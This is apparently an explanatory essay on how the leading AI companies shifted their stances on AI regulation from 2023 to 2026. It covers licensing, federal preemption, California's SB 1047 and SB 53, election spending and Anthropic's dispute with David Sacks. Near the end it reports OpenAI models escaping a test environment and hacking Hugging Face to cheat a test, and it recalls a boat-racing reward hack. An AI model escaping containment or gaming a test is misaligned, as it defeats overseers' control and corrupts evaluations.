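# How the Leading AI Companies Changed Their Positions on Regulation, and How Far Anthropic Stood Alone (2023–2026)

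## The kinds of AI regulation in dispute, and OpenAI's 2023 call for a licensing agency

The US Congress took up the regulation of advanced AI in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Since then the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have argued with governments and with each other over what the law should require of them. Laws usually identify these companies by the computing power they use and their annual revenue. The AI safety movement has pressed them throughout. It consists of the researchers, campaign groups, funders and company staff who want policy to address catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

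OpenAI, based in San Francisco, started as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled it, and Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in it. Google competes with OpenAI through its Gemini models. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, became known in AI for its Llama models, which anyone could download and run. Anthropic, the youngest of the four, makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, and it has presented itself from the start as a company built around safety.

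### Kinds of rule

Proposals for regulating these companies differ mainly in who decides whether a model is released. In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release a new model on 1 June. In April its own testers find that the model can guide a biology graduate through most of the work of making a dangerous virus. The managers think filters on the model's answers will solve the problem, but two of the testers disagree.

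Under voluntary commitments, a company's managers decide whether to release a dangerous model. The company may have publicly promised to hold such models back, but it wrote and interprets that promise, and breaking it damages little beyond the company's reputation. New management can also drop the promise. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 (he was back within days), European lawmakers took the episode as an argument for binding law. The headline of Fortune's *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023) included the complaint that nobody can rely on voluntary agreements "brokered by visionary leaders".

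A transparency law makes part of the promise legally binding. The company must publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, and the state can punish it if it doesn't. The release on 1 June is still lawful, but outsiders can read what the plan says about viruses, and they will hear about it if somebody gets past the filters in July.

In a third-party audit, an outside body can check whether a company followed its own safety plan or whether its model is safe. If the plan calls for filters, the first kind of audit confirms that the filters are in place, while the second tests whether they can be bypassed. A company can therefore pass the first and fail the second badly. A failed audit of either kind blocks the model's release only if a law requires it.

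A power to block a release lets an official or a court order the company to hold the model back. The release goes ahead unless they do, so the government has to learn of the problem and act before 1 June. Under licensing, the company needs a government permit before it may release the model (or, in stricter versions, before it may train one), and it has to persuade the agency that the filters work. If the agency has not decided by 1 June, the company has to delay the release.

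This ranking from weak to strong is rough, because a licensing agency without scientists could easily do less than a good auditor, and actual bills combine several kinds of regulation. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included audits, incident reports and pre-deployment safety protocols, according to Tech Policy Press.

Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, is separate from the ladder because it determines who makes the rule, not how strict the rule is. Suppose California requires an audit of the invented model. Congress could override that law and impose the same audit nationally, so that the company faces the same test as before, or it could put nothing in the law's place, so that the managers decide again. OpenAI's March 2025 proposal to Washington was close to the second case. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI wanted the federal government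 to preempt state AI laws and offer companies a voluntary framework. A company that calls for "federal regulation" may therefore want rules that are stricter than state law or much looser.

### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

Two years before that proposal, OpenAI had asked for the strictest kind of rule. Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry. The evening before, he had dined with dozens of members of Congress, several of whom told a broadcaster that he had impressed them (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*).

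Altman's written request was milder than his spoken one and did not include a new US agency. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. Registration is much weaker than licensing, since a company that registers only tells the government what it is doing. He also wanted internal and external testing before release, with published results; standards that a broad group of experts would keep up to date; and international coordination.

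The agency came up in the questioning, and Altman was not the first to raise it. Marcus told Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, that the country probably needed a cabinet-level organisation for AI. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pointed out that nobody may build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and asked Altman whether AI tools needed licences too, and an agency to oversee them. Altman said yes to both. Then John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms in plain English. Altman's reply, preserved in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), is the clearest statement of what OpenAI was asking for:

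1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away.
2. Safety standards would include specific tests that a model must pass before deployment. His example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.
3. Independent experts, from outside both the company and the agency, would audit whether the model meets those standards.

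These are audits in which someone tries to get past the model's filters. In the hypothetical case, the company would have had to pass a set test on dangerous biology, have outsiders confirm the result, and hold a licence.

Altman wanted licensing for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat who could not picture a workable scheme, that it was not meant for what models could do at the time. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, wanted a definition that could go into a statute, and Altman gave him two. The easy one was a threshold of computing power, which lawmakers would have to adjust as algorithms became more efficient. Altman preferred a list of capabilities, which would be harder to write but more accurate. Pressed for examples, he named the ability to manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs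 and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

Altman's manipulation example is hard to reconcile with what he told Hirono. Marcus had already described research, not yet peer reviewed, in which language models changed their users' views, and Altman had called persuasion one of his greatest concerns for the coming election. Taken literally, his threshold might well have covered GPT-4, which OpenAI was then selling. He was speaking off the cuff and said so, which is a reason not to read much into his wording. But the threshold determines whether a licensing law applies to anyone, and Altman had not come with a worked-out one.

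Several senators responded warmly. Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them". The law firm Pillsbury listed him, Graham, Peter Welch of Vermont and Cory Booker of New Jersey as supporters of a federal AI agency. Welch had introduced a bill for a digital regulator the year before. The two senators who ran the subcommittee had doubts. Its Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, warned that the companies would "run circles around" an agency without money and scientific expertise. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, thought that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee, and preferred to let injured people sue.

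AI companies also disagreed about whether to create a licensing agency. IBM wanted rules for particular risky uses of AI, enforced by existing regulators, and when Graham asked Montgomery whether there should be a new agency, she answered "I don't think so." But shortly after the hearing, Axios (2023) reported, Microsoft published a blueprint in which a new agency would license "highly capable" models. Congress passed no such law, and Fortune (2025) described Altman's next message to the Senate, in May 2025, as "worlds away" from his 2023 testimony.

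### Whom a licence would protect

Within two days, critics were saying that OpenAI had asked for protection from competitors. AIwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023) quoted Alex Ratner, head of Snorkel AI, who accepted that the risks were serious but called the proposal self-serving and "designed to reserve AI for a chosen few like OpenAI". Tim Sweeney of Epic Games considered requiring a licence to write code as abhorrent as requiring one to speak. Florian Douetteau, who ran the software firm Dataiku, welcomed the proposal.

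Ratner was describing what economists call regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to serve itself, for example by burdening its rivals. (David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, would make the same charge against Anthropic in 2025.) Marcus, who wanted an agency, had warned at the hearing that rules could be so demanding that only the big companies could comply with them. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, told the Washington Examiner that startups might not have the time or money for the legal process, and that licences could severely limit open-source developers.

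The economist Joshua Gans extended this argument. A successful startup can either go through licensing or sell itself to a firm that already holds a licence. Because licensing is costly, selling looks more attractive and the startup's price falls, so the incumbent ends up buying its would-be rivals cheaply. Gans saw the same pattern in biotechnology, where drug regulation has left the large pharmaceutical companies in the stronger position.

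Altman told Welch that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that a law should avoid burdens that his company could handle and a smaller one couldn't. Six days later he and two co-founders put this position in writing in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict their deployment. Companies and open-source projects below "a significant capability threshold" would not face licences or audits of this kind.

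That answers Mittelsteadt's worry for most startups, since a firm with a modest model would never have to deal with the agency. It does much less to answer Gans's, which was about the startup that grows until it reaches the threshold. OpenAI could reply that the licence would hardly be the main obstacle for such a firm because, as Altman told Booker, the resources required mean that few companies will ever be able to train frontier models. This reply has some merit, but a rival that did raise the money would still need a licence from an agency that the incumbents had helped to design. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) took a middle position, rejecting licences as impractical and anti-competitive but keeping the idea of a dedicated regulator that develops and enforces standards.

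None of this shows whether OpenAI meant what it said, and a rule that suits a company can still be a good rule. Paul Barrett of New York University told Axios he feared that companies enthusiastic about regulation in general would go on to find fault with each specific bill. One bill was already far advanced in the European Union.

### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sorted systems by risk, and those classed as "high-risk" would have to meet strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes what OpenAI wanted from the law, based on documents TIME obtained from the European Commission. In June 2022, three OpenAI staff told Commission officials they were worried that general-purpose systems would be classed as high-risk by default. That September, the company sent a seven-page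 white paper arguing that its language model GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself", though customers could use it for high-risk purposes.

In the paper, OpenAI asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. It also asked for exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, and for providers to be allowed to update a system for safety reasons without first waiting for a lengthy official assessment. The text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 did not contain the amendment, and it gave "foundation models", large models trained on broad data, their own lighter set of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to loosen the Act's burden on large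 AI providers, so OpenAI's influence on the result is hard to estimate.

The dates somewhat weaken the contrast with Washington. OpenAI wrote the white paper eight months before the Senate hearing and two months before it released ChatGPT. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that European policymakers had requested the company's comments on a draft that had since changed a great deal. Perrigo reports one meeting in 2023, on 31 March, at which OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features.

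Altman's public remarks are better evidence for the months in question. On 24 May, eight days after he testified, he told reporters that the current draft of the Act "would be overregulating". He said OpenAI would try to comply but would cease operations in Europe if it could not. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that the rules were not negotiable. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reported that by 26 May Altman had "no plans to leave".

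A company can honestly want a strict licence for future systems and still think that the EU's high-risk class was the wrong place for GPT-3. But OpenAI asked for strict rules in Washington and not in Brussels. Every request to Brussels that Perrigo reports would have made the Act lighter, and a Commission source said of the June 2022 meeting that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". By May 2023 Altman was also criticising the Act in public, so OpenAI's objections were not secret, and the clearer contrast is between what it asked of the two capitals. The licence, as Altman described it to Hirono, would not have applied to any model OpenAI had on the market in 2023, while the high-risk class would have put duties on those models as soon as the Act applied. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, who read the white paper for TIME, made a similar point.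 He said that OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and listed its safety measures with pride, but refused once anyone proposed to make those measures the legal minimum.

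## The 2025 campaign for federal preemption, and the election money behind each side

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and rescinded Joe Biden's executive order, which had placed light safety duties on AI companies. A month later his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what to put into a national AI Action Plan and received 8,755 comments, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all sent one. The officials reading them had already announced their views, so the four documents are better evidence of what each company wanted from this government than of what it believed about AI.

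### The submissions of March 2025

Export controls limit which foreign buyers may get advanced American chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a "diffusion rule" that sorted countries into three tiers and capped how many chips most of them could buy. Fair use is the doctrine in US copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's permission. AI companies rely on it when they train models on books and articles.

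| | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Override those on frontier-model security, for companies that join a voluntary federal scheme | Override those that affect frontier models | Warned that differing state rules raise costs | No request |
| Testing of models | Voluntary, with the Commerce Department | Voluntary; other countries accept the home government's test | No request reported | Build government capacity now; require tests if evidence shows critical risks |
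| Liability | Protection for companies in the scheme | None for misuse by customers | No request reported | No request |
| Export controls | Keep the tiers, move more countries into the top one | Fewer burdens on cloud companies | None on open models | Tighter |
| Copyright | Protect training as fair use | Protect fair use and text mining | Executive order declaring training fair use | No request |

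Like OpenAI, Google plainly asked for federal preemption of state AI laws. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) called preemption for frontier models "properly a federal prerogative" and complained that policymakers had long paid too much attention to AI's risks. Google wanted federal rules to address particular uses of AI, such as emergency medicine, and to build on existing law in those fields. It also asked that developers bear no responsibility when customers misuse a model, arguing that the developer often cannot see what a customer does with it. That is reasonable for many products, but much less so for the dangerous-biology model in the hypothetical case, whose developer learned of the danger from its own testers in April.

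Meta did not publicise its proposals (Meyer 2025, *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*), but it gave a copy to Platformer (*America crafts an AI action plan*). Most of the document defended the open release of the Llama models. Meta told the White House that export controls on such models would leave open models to Chinese companies like DeepSeek, whose freely available R1 model had startled the industry that winter. State law was a lower priority. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* summarised Meta's point as a warning that fragmented rules would raise costs and stifle innovation.

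Anthropic was the only one of the four to raise the possibility of mandatory testing. Anthropic (2025) wrote that developers "should be required" to test their systems if evidence showed critical risks to national security, and that the government first needed the staff and computers to gather such evidence. Its own evidence was that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting aspects of biological weapons development, and that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of the questions Anthropic's testers asked about such weapons, even when the malicious intent was obvious. Anthropic also asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department office that tested models under voluntary agreements with the companies. It wanted a ban on selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export controls, and a lower limit on the orders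 that buyers in middle-tier countries could place without review. The existing limit was 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million.

Anthropic's proposals in March 2025 were milder than its reputation would suggest. It asked the government to "encourage" companies to share more about how they test and secure their models, but did not ask for a law requiring this. Unlike OpenAI and Google, it said nothing about preempting state AI laws, and it had not yet come out against the idea.

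Platformer's author, who disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, thought the company was disguising safety as national security to be heard. He counted one use of the word "safety" in the submissions of OpenAI and Google, and none in Meta's. OpenAI actually used the word at least three times, though one was in the name of the AI Safety Institute and another in a call for "pro-growth safety and security policies".

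### What OpenAI offered in exchange for preemption

OpenAI put its request first in the document, under the heading "Preemption: Ensuring the Freedom to Innovate". OpenAI (2025) wrote that state legislators had introduced 781 AI-related bills that year. It argued that such laws would slow down only the American side of the race with China, because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones.

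OpenAI proposed replacing the state laws with a "purely voluntary and optional" partnership between the federal government and AI companies. The Commerce Department would run it, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute. Companies that joined would keep officials informed about their models' risks and capabilities, and could have the models tested on secure federal premises. The government would develop technical standards for evaluating frontier models and protecting them against national security risks, and would compare American models with foreign ones. In return, the companies would get classified intelligence about threats, protection for the information they shared, an easier path to government contracts, and "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on frontier-model security.

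The proposal's opening paragraph and its specific request differ in how much state law they would have removed. The opening promises relief from all 781 bills, many of which had nothing to do with frontier models. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) interpreted it this broadly, saying preemption could eliminate the bills instantly. The specific request covers only state rules about the security of frontier models, and its one example is California's vetoed SB 1047. Read literally, it also covers only the companies that join. But even this version would have removed the laws aimed at catastrophic risk, which mattered most to the AI safety movement.

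Suppose OpenAI's proposed scheme had existed when the company in the hypothetical case was preparing its 1 June release. The company joins, and in April it takes the model to a federal laboratory, where government scientists confirm what the company's own testers found and tell the managers. Nothing in OpenAI's proposal lets the scientists stop the release or obliges the company to publish the result, and California can no longer require its own safety protocol. The managers still decide whether to release the model, as they would under voluntary commitments, but they are better informed and the government knows what is coming. That advance notice has real value, but agreeing to the tests was not much of a concession. Meyer pointed out that OpenAI and most of the other leading companies had already promised the Biden administration much the same tests without getting preemption in return.

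Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI wrote in its principles for "democratic AI" that developers should follow common-sense safety standards and be "held accountable when they don't", but the proposal does not identify who would hold them accountable.

### Altman's testimony of 8 May 2025

Two months later Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, whose Republican chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, wanted to keep regulation light. Cruz described SB 1047 as "a California DMV for AI model registration" and said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated", although the legislature had passed it. He then asked how much a European-style system of prior government approval would harm America's chances in the AI race. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

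*Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), which reproduces the hearing, summarised this as a rejection of proposals that would make developers vet their systems before release. That goes too far, because Cruz had asked about government approval, and a law can require a company to test its own model without giving any official the power to refuse it. Altman also gave milder answers that day. When Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether self-regulation was sufficient, Altman said no, and that "some policy is good". He also agreed with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that regulation should be based on risk.

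So Altman had not turned against every kind of rule, but he had reversed his central request. In 2023 he asked for a national licensing system, which would require government approval in advance. In 2025 he called such approval disastrous, and OpenAI proposed a voluntary arrangement instead. His defenders can point out that he had made his 2023 request to Congress, not to the states, and that OpenAI still wanted a single national rule in 2025.

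Altman had meant the licence for future systems that approached artificial general intelligence, so he could consistently oppose approvals for the models of 2025. But OpenAI's March submission, which no longer asked for a licence, opened by describing America's AI sector as one that "approaches artificial general intelligence". By the company's own account, the systems he had wanted to license were closer than before.

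Altman told Schatz that as he had "learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid of regulation going too far. He told another senator that OpenAI's staff joked about new features being unavailable in the European Union because of its long approval process. He was not the only one to change position. At the same hearing Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned against "pre-approval requirements", two years after Microsoft had published its own blueprint for a licensing agency. Altman was more reluctant than Smith, though. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to set standards for AI. Smith and the two other witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

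### The moratorium

OpenAI had conceded in a footnote to its submission that preemption would take an act of Congress. On 22 May 2025, two weeks after the hearing, the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. This moratorium went well beyond OpenAI's specific request. It covered laws on automated hiring and AI-generated fakes as well as frontier models, and it created no federal scheme, not even a voluntary one.

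The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the preemption measure. Much of the lobbying went through trade associations such as Incompas, which represents technology and telecommunications companies. An association lets its members press for an unpopular measure without each having to defend it in public, which makes it hard to tell how much any one of them cared.

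Anthropic first commented publicly on the moratorium on 5 June, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times that a ten-year ban was "far too blunt an instrument", given how fast the technology was moving. He proposed a national transparency law for frontier developers and accepted that it could replace the states' own. He therefore agreed with the moratorium's supporters that there should be a single federal rule, but disagreed that states should have to stop regulating AI before one existed.

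In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the clause so that states would risk losing federal broadband money if they enforced AI laws. Forty state attorneys general had already objected to the House version, and seventeen Republican governors now asked the Senate to drop the clause. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried about the clause's effect on her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version, withdrew her support a day later, and moved to strike the whole clause. The Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment on 1 July.

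That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted to strike the moratorium once they saw they had lost. It is also weak evidence of the AI safety movement's strength. The movement and Anthropic had both campaigned against the moratorium, but the senators who decided the matter were hearing from governors, child-safety groups and country musicians.

Anthropic objected to this proposal more than to the administration. When the White House published the Action Plan later in July, Anthropic welcomed its support for data centres and safety testing, and noted that many of the plan's recommendations matched its own submission. It added that strict export controls and transparency standards were still missing.

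### The European code of practice

The companies divided differently that same month over the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July. The code is voluntary and describes how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most powerful models, and calls for them to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

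OpenAI and Anthropic said that month that they would sign the code. Google followed on 30 July, but warned that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development of AI. In March it had already asked Washington to oppose "overly broad disclosure requirements" of the kind Europe was considering. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went far beyond the Act.

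Meta therefore stood alone on this question. The split also shows how much a company's position can depend on the options it has. OpenAI and Google had a chance of avoiding any binding rule in Washington, but in Europe the law was already in force, and signing was probably the cheaper way to comply.

### Company money and personal money

Only Congress could override the states, so both sides next tried to influence who sat in it. Leading the Future, a super PAC, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The group wanted a single national framework for AI and opposed candidates who backed strict state laws. Its donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Federal Election Commission filings show that Brockman and his wife,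 Anna, gave it $25 million in 2025.

The Brockmans gave their own money, so this was not a corporate contribution. It still shows what one of OpenAI's most senior people wanted from the elections, and it is fair to ask whether he would have spent so much against the company's wishes.

Meta spent company money through its own super PACs. The first two were the American Technology Excellence Project and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. The New York Times reported that Meta had committed $65 million to these and two newer ones by February 2026. The groups concentrated on state races. This makes sense because Congress had just failed to stop states from passing AI laws, and a friendlier state legislature achieves part of what preemption would have done.

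Anthropic also gave company money. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and works with allied super PACs. Two former members of Congress lead it, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. By September Anthropic's gifts had reportedly reached $40 million, so Meta did not outspend it by much in company money. But with the money from the investors and executives behind Leading the Future, which said it had raised $125 million in 2025 alone, the side that wanted fewer state rules had several times as much as the other side.

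These sums are large compared with what the companies spend on lobbying. In 2025 Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying and Google more than $10 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported roughly $3 million each. Anthropic gave one political group about thirteen times what it spent on federal lobbying that year.

### The Bores primary

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a transparency law for frontier developers. He was running for an open congressional seat in Manhattan, in a district so heavily Democratic that the primary on 23 June 2026 would in effect decide the election.

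Few of the attacks dealt with frontier AI. The super PAC's Democratic arm, Think Big, ran advertisements about Bores's former job at the data company Palantir and Palantir's work for the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Bores answered that he had left Palantir over that work, and pointed out that Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, was a donor to Leading the Future. He used the attacks to raise money and to present himself as the candidate the AI industry feared. A super PAC allied with Public First Action bought advertisements supporting him.

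Bores lost the primary, but it is hard to say how much the industry's money contributed. The field was crowded and included Micah Lasher, a former aide to the retiring congressman Jerrold Nadler, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy. Voters who turned against Bores because of ICE were not voting against AI regulation. Their reasons hardly matter to Leading the Future, because his defeat can still deter state legislators from sponsoring AI bills. They can see that the sponsor of the last one faced a campaign worth millions and is not in Congress. The group's organisers had a model in Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent heavily against unfriendly candidates in 2024 with advertisements that seldom mentioned cryptocurrency. The super PAC's campaign against Bores could no longer stop the RAISE Act itself, because Governor Kathy Hochul had signed an amended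 version six months before the primary.

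## Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 and its dispute with David Sacks

California enacted a transparency law for frontier developers on its second attempt, three months before New York did. State senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire an outside auditor to check their compliance. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the attorney general could have asked a court to intervene before any harm occurred. In the hypothetical case, California could therefore have tried to stop the 1 June release. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August, arguing that weapons risks were a federal matter and that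 the bill would drive engineers out of the state. Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, and ThePrint reported that Google had also raised concerns. Anthropic had offered its support if Wiener removed or changed several provisions, including the state's broad powers to act before harm. He adopted many of its amendments. On the day of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was "not certain of this". Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

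### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on frontier models. Their June 2025 report discussed transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Most of its duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The table is based on the text of the statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

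| | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Report with each new model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | The same, plus summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
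| Risks from models used inside the company | No duty | Send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
| Fines | None in the penalty clause | Up to $1 million per violation |

Developers in both groups must also leave their safety staff free to report dangers to the authorities. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

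Suppose the company in the hypothetical case has more than $500 million in revenue. By 1 June it must publish a summary of what its testers found about the virus, though it may redact details that would endanger the public. No official can block the release. If the company breaks a promise in its own framework, the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million. But the law does not require a report if somebody gets past the filters in July and no harm follows. If harm does follow, the public will normally learn of the incident only from an anonymised annual summary.

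SB 53 dropped SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, its shutdown requirement and its audits. It also dropped SB 1047's fines of up to 10 per cent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first offence. For a model with $100 million of computing costs, that fine could have reached $10 million, ten times SB 53's maximum. An earlier draft of SB 53 had kept more of SB 1047's approach, with audits from 2030, fines of up to $10 million and a revenue threshold of $100 million. All three had changed by the version of 5 September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) attributed the changes to opponents' concerns.

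### Where the companies stood

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after that version. Anthropic (2025) wrote that it would have preferred a federal law but that progress in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Its main argument was that a law would hold companies to the same standard. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety frameworks, but without a law, companies might cut back their safety programmes and disclosures to keep up with rivals as models became more powerful. Anthropic also wanted developers to describe their tests in more detail and regulators to be able to update the rules, but it did not ask for the audits to be restored.

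The endorsement is hard to reconcile with part of Anthropic's 2024 letter. The company wrote then that any good law needed "harder incentives", such as stronger liability for catastrophes, because under transparency alone companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk little more than public disapproval. California can penalize a company under SB 53 for breaking its safety plan, but not for writing a weak one. After the veto, Anthropic may have judged that this was the strongest law it could get.

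Four weeks before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), did not mention the bill by name. He asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Signing the European code would have committed a company to much of what SB 53 demands. A federal agreement might have committed it only to voluntary tests, so the proposal could have let a company replace its legal duties in California with terms it had negotiated itself. The final law contains a much narrower version of the idea, which lets California accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict.

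The committee listed neither Google nor Meta as a supporter or an opponent of the bill. The Chamber of Progress, an industry association, opposed it. TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which Google and Meta belong, said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. They wanted developers to have 60 days to correct violations before any fine. They also thought the law's coverage should depend on how dangerous a model was, since DeepSeek had shown that a small developer could build a powerful one. This change would have brought more start-ups under the law.

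Anthropic stood alone in a narrow sense, as the only frontier developer to endorse SB 53 in its own name before the legislature passed it. Outside the industry, labour unions, the University of California, Common Sense Media and many AI safety groups also supported the bill. Other developers also followed the practices that the law made compulsory. None of the other three companies had registered formal opposition, although *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill.

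In December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). By August 2026, OpenAI wanted a stricter version of the law. In July, two of its models had escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on a test. OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. These requests addressed a gap in SB 53, whose reporting duty mostly depends on death, injury or catastrophic damage. A break-in like this one would have had to be reported, if at all, under a clause about models that deceive their developers. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the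 AI law it once fought* quoted Lehane as explaining that AI's capabilities had reached "a different moment".

### The exchange of October 2025

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its policy work, published a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) said he was optimistic about what AI would be able to do and "deeply afraid" of what might go wrong. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at AI, he said, find "a real and mysterious creature". He also recalled an experiment from his years at OpenAI, in which software learning a boat-racing game never finished the race because it could score more points by circling, crashing and setting the boat on fire.

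The policy passage was short and fairly mild. Clark wanted the public to force companies to share data on jobs and mental health and publish details about AI systems whose goals diverge from people's. He did not mention SB 53 or ask for licensing. But he said that a public crisis would give policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising Trump on AI as a special government employee, responded on X the next day, 14 October. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of being "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses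 Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas.

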